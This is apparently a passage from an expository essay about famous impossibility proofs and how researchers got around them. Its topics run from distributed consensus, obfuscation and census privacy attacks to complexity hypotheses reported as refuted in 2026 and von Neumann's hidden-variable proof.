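Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on which of two payments came first. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published a proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer might crash. The other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. If they always wait for it, a crash can stop them forever, and if they go ahead without it, they may contradict a decision it has already made. The proof shows that an adversary who controls the order of messages can keep the computers undecided forever.

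Engineers kept the requirement that the computers never disagree and gave up the guarantee that they always finish. In Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol and the later Raft protocol, one computer acts as leader, and a decision needs a majority. With five computers, any two groups of three share at least one member, so conflicting decisions cannot both pass. If the leader seems to have failed, the others elect a new one. Very slow messages could cause endless elections, so Raft has each computer wait a random time before standing for election, which makes repeated ties unlikely. Many databases and cloud services now depend on such protocols. The protocols can still stall when the network performs badly enough, as the theorem implies.

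This proof guided research well because it separated two requirements that engineers might otherwise have tried to meet together. It also didn't delay progress. In 1983, the year Fischer, Lynch and Paterson first presented their result, Michael Ben-Or described a randomized protocol in which the computers finish with probability 1.

### Hiding how a program works

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can understand how. Under the strongest definition, someone who has the code can learn only what they could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program.

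1. Let program C output a secret number β when it receives a secret password α, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let program D take another program's code as input, run that program on α, and output 1 if the result is β.
3. Anyone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get 1.
4. Someone who can only run C and D has no code to give to D and little chance of guessing α. To that person, C looks like a program that always outputs 0.

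Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program, whose code therefore always reveals something. Many cryptographers took the result as bad news for general-purpose obfuscation. But the same paper proposed a weaker definition, under which two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs must be indistinguishable after obfuscation. The argument about C and D doesn't apply to this definition.

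For more than a decade, nobody knew whether the weaker kind of obfuscation was possible or of much use. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a construction in 2013, and other work that year showed that many cryptographic tools could be built from this kind of obfuscation. Cryptographers broke several of the early proposals. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. It was far too slow for ordinary software, so it was more a theoretical success than a practical one.

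### Statistics that reveal a database

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published a proof that affected practice more directly. They considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a disease. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have the disease, but the answers are slightly inaccurate. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover nearly the whole database by asking about somewhat more than n random groups.

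Suppose the database covers a million people and the attacker's guess is wrong about 10,000 of them. If the attacker asks for the number of cases in a random half of the population, the number under this guess will typically differ from the truth by 50 or more. If every published answer is within 10 of the truth, the attacker can rule out the guess with one such question at least about two times in three. After enough questions, the only guesses left are almost entirely correct.

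Ordinary tables can have the same effect on a small scale. Suppose a table reports that a city block has three residents with a mean age of 40 and a median age of 35, and that the two women among them have a mean age of 30. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 60, so the man is 60. The middle resident is 35, so the women are 35 and 25.

The US Census Bureau tested the danger on its own tables from the 2010 census, which it had protected mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. Its researchers reconstructed a record of every resident's location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. These records matched the confidential ones exactly for 46% of the population, and for 71% if ages could be off by a year. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases, the researchers attached names to 138 million people, and the names were correct for 52 million of them, or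 17% of the population.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith had developed this method in 2006, partly in response to such attacks. It adds random noise to the statistics so that changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. The Bureau published exact population totals for the states but added noise to most figures for smaller areas.

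Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared its reconstruction with guessing. Many blocks contain someone of any given common age and sex, and in their simulation, chance alone could account for most of the matches. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that trial versions of the 2020 data undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, which matters for drawing electoral districts. The Bureau reduced the noise before the final release. For the main redistricting tables about people, it set ε at 17.14, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

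Ruggles and Van Riper's objection to the 46% figure is strong, since a match means little if a random guess would often match too. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which implies that an agency can't publish unlimited accurate statistics and keep the records secret. But the theorem doesn't show how close the 2010 tables came to that limit. To find out, the Bureau needed its experiment and a proper comparison with random guessing.

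### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

In all these cases the theorem remained true. But the lower bounds based on the 3SUM hypothesis lost their basis when the hypothesis turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also refuted a similar hypothesis about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had believed that this required about n³ steps for n points, but the new algorithm takes about n^2.9995.

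The algorithm came from an unrelated task. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, without human input during the session. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

Its main step takes two long lists of small sets and counts, for certain pairs, how many elements the two sets share. One matrix multiplication gives the count for every pair, but this is wasteful if we want only some of them. The new method does only the calculations that the wanted counts need, and reuses them. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a version in which each count is the sum of six products that it shares with other counts,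 minus one product of its own. Older reductions turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this problem.

The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1.6% less than n². The saving would reach one half only at about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, or about 10⁶⁰² points for shortest paths. These figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

The effect on other lower bounds depends on the direction of the reduction. Problems equivalent to shortest paths, such as finding the second-shortest route between two points in a directed network, now have slightly faster algorithms too. Other problems, such as deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line, are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, so a fast method for 3SUM doesn't help with them. The best known method for the three-point problem still takes n² steps, but the main evidence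 that no faster method exists has disappeared. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes such chains of reductions as intact, "but with no valid source of hardness".

Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed some hypotheses that their method did not affect, including the strong exponential time hypothesis. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted both it and the ordinary exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic published its own. Both hypotheses concern puzzles with n on/off switches and a set of rules. Each rule gives required positions for a few switches, and a solution must put at least one of those switches in its required position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, the exponent must grow in proportion to n, but in the new algorithm it grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n), which is slightly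 slower than n.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated that for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the algorithm is guaranteed to be faster than trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No puzzle that large could exist. The algorithm may run faster than its guarantee, but the proof gives no reason to expect a benefit in practice.

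Many of the old lower bounds also survive with small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. In one form, it states that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. For example, under ETH, finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat map once requires an exponent proportional to √n, or n^0.5. Under the weaker hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a WIRED headline that declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

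Sharper bounds are harder to preserve. The edit distance between two texts is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and the standard method takes n² steps for texts of length n. The evidence that no method is much faster relied on the strong hypothesis, so *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new hypothesis to support that claim. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for proofs that need no hypothesis, but notes that current techniques are far from producing them for general computers.

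Reasons for believing a conjecture differ in strength. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft explaining that he believed all three hypotheses because many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He had a reason he found more compelling for believing that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, which was that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in a vast class. He wished for a similar reason to believe the three hypotheses, but doubted it was possible.

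The October algorithms don't threaten this older belief. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they give nothing new for problems such as planning a salesman's route, because translating those into switch puzzles requires too many switches. He adds that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. So the algorithms don't weaken the theorems of Blum and Rivest and of van Rooij and colleagues, which depend only on the older belief. But a conditional bound that depends mainly on a record of failed attempts deserves less trust now that AI systems are making their own attempts.

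### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Physics has a similar dispute over whether a famous proof was wrong or people misread it. Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory would add facts about each particle that determine every result in advance. In 1932, John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out such theories.

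The proof assumes that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure the two together. Quantum mechanics satisfies this assumption. But von Neumann also applied it to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result, so that each average is the value itself. An electron's spin shows why the assumption is too strong for these states. If X and Y are the spin along two perpendicular directions, the spin along the diagonal between them is (X + Y)/√2. In suitable units, measuring any of the three gives +1 or −1. But if the fixed values had to add up in the same way, the diagonal value would be −1.41, 0 or 1.41, none of which a measurement can give.

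Grete Hermann criticized the assumption behind von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in 1935, but few physicists noticed. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, and in 1966 John Bell explained why the proof did not rule it out. Bell later called the proof foolish. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks argue that he meant to prove, and did prove, only that hidden variables could not fit into the mathematical structure that quantum mechanics gives to physical quantities. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack reply that he did claim the broader conclusion and overlooked the weakness of his assumption.

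Both sides accept that the calculation is valid and that it does not rule out Bohm's theory. They disagree about what von Neumann thought he had shown, which matters for his reputation but not for the standing of hidden-variable theories. For about two decades, people gave more weight to the conclusion they attributed to him than to the assumption behind it.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that von Neumann encouraged a similar overstatement in logic. Kurt Gödel proved that ordinary arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove a particular formula expressing its own consistency. Von Neumann took this to mean that no proof of arithmetic's consistency can use only arithmetic's own methods. Artemov's counterargument leaves Gödel's theorem intact. He describes a procedure that takes any number and produces a proof in arithmetic that the number does not encode a contradiction,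 and he proves, also in arithmetic, that the procedure always works. This counts as a proof of consistency only if one accepts a family of separate proofs in place of a single formula.

### What the cases have in common

In the cases that caused the longest delays, people relied on a claim nobody had proved. Minsky and Papert's theorem did not cover trained hidden layers, and von Neumann's did not cover theories like Bohm's. Arrow's theorem likewise discouraged economists for decades, although it covered only methods that ignore comparisons of welfare. A proof was more useful to researchers when the people who published it also described a way forward, as Barak and colleagues did. Researchers still took 19 years to build the weaker kind of obfuscation on well-studied assumptions, so knowing which requirement to drop doesn't make the remaining work easy.

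The cases also differ in who could change the requirements. Engineers could accept a database that occasionally stalls, and people training networks could add hidden units. This fits Recht's argument that practitioners can change the rules. The Census Bureau could not control what an attacker did with its published tables, so it could only publish fewer or less accurate statistics. A proof therefore deserves more weight when someone outside the developer's control, such as an opponent, sets the requirements.

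These cases are famous partly because something surprising happened, so they are not a random sample of impossibility proofs. A proof that simply stopped people from attempting the impossible is less likely to become famous. Nobody knows how many wasted projects Turing's 90-year-old theorem about the halting problem has prevented. Gasarch's favorite conjectures are not a random sample either. He counted three that were disproved in October and a fourth, the unique games conjecture, that turned out to be true. To estimate how often people find a useful way around a proof, one could trace what engineers later did about every problem in a survey such as Lynch's, which has more than a hundred results.
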